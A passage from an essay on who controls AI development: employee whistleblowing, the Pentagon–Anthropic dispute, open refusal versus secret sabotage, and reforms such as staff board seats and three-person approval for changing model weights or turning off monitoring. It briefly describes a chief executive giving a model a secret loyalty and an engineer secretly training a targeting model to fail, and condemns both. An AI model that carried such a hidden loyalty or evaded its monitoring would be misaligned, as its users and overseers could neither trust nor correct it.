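Contractors' staff have some whistleblower protection when they report "a substantial and specific danger", but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

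A mixed arrangement could also be safer than either a company or an agency alone. Staff could report their executives to the government, and the company could refuse improper requests from officials. This works only while the company is able to refuse, which it probably isn't if the government is its only customer.

### Should unelected staff be able to say no?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who has the right to decide. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive he wouldn't let any company object to individual uses. In the statement reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said the president and the American people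 would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His objection applies even more strongly to tech companies' employees.

The appeals court majority that upheld the designation was concerned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

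Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* replies that a company may decide what it sells, just as the military may decide what it buys. A company that declines to sell isn't commanding anyone, because the military can go to another supplier. This is convincing when there is another supplier, but it was less so in February 2026, when Claude was the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work. A sole supplier that withdrew in the middle of a war would come close to having the veto Hegseth described. Refusing before signing a contract, or giving months of notice, avoids most of this problem.

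Elected officials also disagreed with one another. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the Pentagon's threats a "chilling abuse of government power". An administration is only one part of an elected government, and a refusal that delays a policy can give Congress time to decide.

A company board has a weaker claim to employees' obedience than an elected government does, because voters didn't choose it. But the board may be the only body that can restrain a chief executive. When OpenAI's board tried to do so in 2023, the staff used their leverage to defeat it.

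### Open refusal, resignation, delay and sabotage

Nou's *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below* describes, without recommending, tactics that American civil servants have used to resist, including working slowly, building a written record, leaking, suing and resigning. Environmental officials under George W. Bush compiled more than 600 pages on how the law might let them regulate greenhouse gases, although the head of their agency was sceptical. Immigration officers sued over President Obama's instructions on undocumented immigrants because they thought the instructions required them to break the law. Advocates of giving officials more power to resist should expect officials to use it against policies the advocates support, too.

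Nou has also proposed conditions under which officials may disobey openly, and Michael Herz summarises them in a 2019 review for Jotwell, an online law journal. The order must clearly violate an important value, such as legality or scientific integrity. Superiors must have stopped listening to their staff, and the official must have tried every internal channel that might work. The official must also keep to matters within their expertise and accept the legal consequences. Herz adds that the disobedience should be proportionate to the wrong.

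One objection is that an official who can't accept an order should just quit. Nou replies that quitting has its own drawbacks for both the official and the government. She accepts that open disobedience will provoke a backlash from the president.

Ingber proposes a sliding scale in which more aggressive tactics need stronger reasons. Any disagreement justifies asking questions or writing a critical memo, but refusing to act requires more than disagreement. Suppose tests show that a targeting model is wrong 10% of the time, and a manager tells an engineer in a government project to report 2%. The engineer is right to refuse on Ingber's scale, because the order is to falsify facts. But if she withholds the accurate report because she opposes the war, she is acting without authority and may lose her job.

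On this view, open refusal and resignation are the easiest tactics to defend, because leaders know what has happened and can change the plan, argue or find someone else. Delay is harder to judge. Asking for a legal opinion is part of an official's job, even if it takes a month, but pretending to have lost a file deceives the people she works for.

Sabotage is much worse. An engineer who secretly trained a targeting model to fail would endanger soldiers who relied on it, and nobody could correct her if she was mistaken. Like a chief executive who gives a model a secret loyalty, she would also be making the model serve her wishes while it appeared to serve its users.

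Employees should therefore be able to refuse openly and report what they know, but they shouldn't be able to secretly block a lawful policy that elected leaders have chosen. But legality can't be the test in every case. Ingber warns that if illegality is the only good reason to refuse, lawyers have nearly all the power to resist and other experts have almost none. The argument for deferring to elected leaders also assumes that voters can replace them later, so it is weakest when the AI system would help those leaders avoid losing power.

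### Four reforms and their costs

Google DeepMind's union organisers want a right to decline projects on moral grounds. This right would protect employees' consciences, but it would also remove critics from the projects that most need them. If five people on a team of 50 opt out, managers can replace them with five who have no objection, and the team loses the people most likely to notice the next problem. Soldiers and others who run military systems would also need to opt out well before an operation, because a sudden refusal could get people killed.

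**Staff seats on boards.** Brookings suggests that AI researchers press for an elected representative on the company's board, or for works councils, through which staff advise executives. Large German companies give employees up to half the seats on their supervisory boards. An employee on the board could learn about a contract before the company signed it, but might have to keep it secret from colleagues.

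The obvious drawback is slower decisions, although the essay argues that companies can become more competitive by sharing power well. A more serious problem is that employees often own shares and admire their leaders. A director representing staff on OpenAI's board in November 2023 would very likely have voted to keep Sam Altman.

**Protected reporting inside a central project.** Hastings-Woodhouse notes it is unclear whether whistleblower law protects people who use an agency's dissent channel. She suggests protecting anyone who makes a report that they reasonably believe would make a catastrophe less likely. She also proposes a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee reconstruction in Afghanistan, but with AI expertise.

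These reforms would let more people see the project's secrets, and experts would spend time on false alarms. Few people understand both AI and auditing. The reforms would help least against a lawful but dangerous military use. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's oversight board to judge technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic decisions to others.

A project could require three people to agree before anyone changes a model's weights, turns off its monitoring or connects it to police records. If each of them independently had a 50% chance of approving an improper request, all three would approve it 12.5% of the time. If the leader chose three loyal people who each had a 90% chance, all three would approve it 73% of the time. The approvers should therefore come from different organisations, and the leader shouldn't be able to dismiss them.

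The rule would also block some proper requests. If each approver wrongly rejected 5% of them, the project would lose about 14%. Requiring only two of the three approvals would reduce that to less than 1%, but it would raise the share of improper requests approved from 12.5% to 50%.
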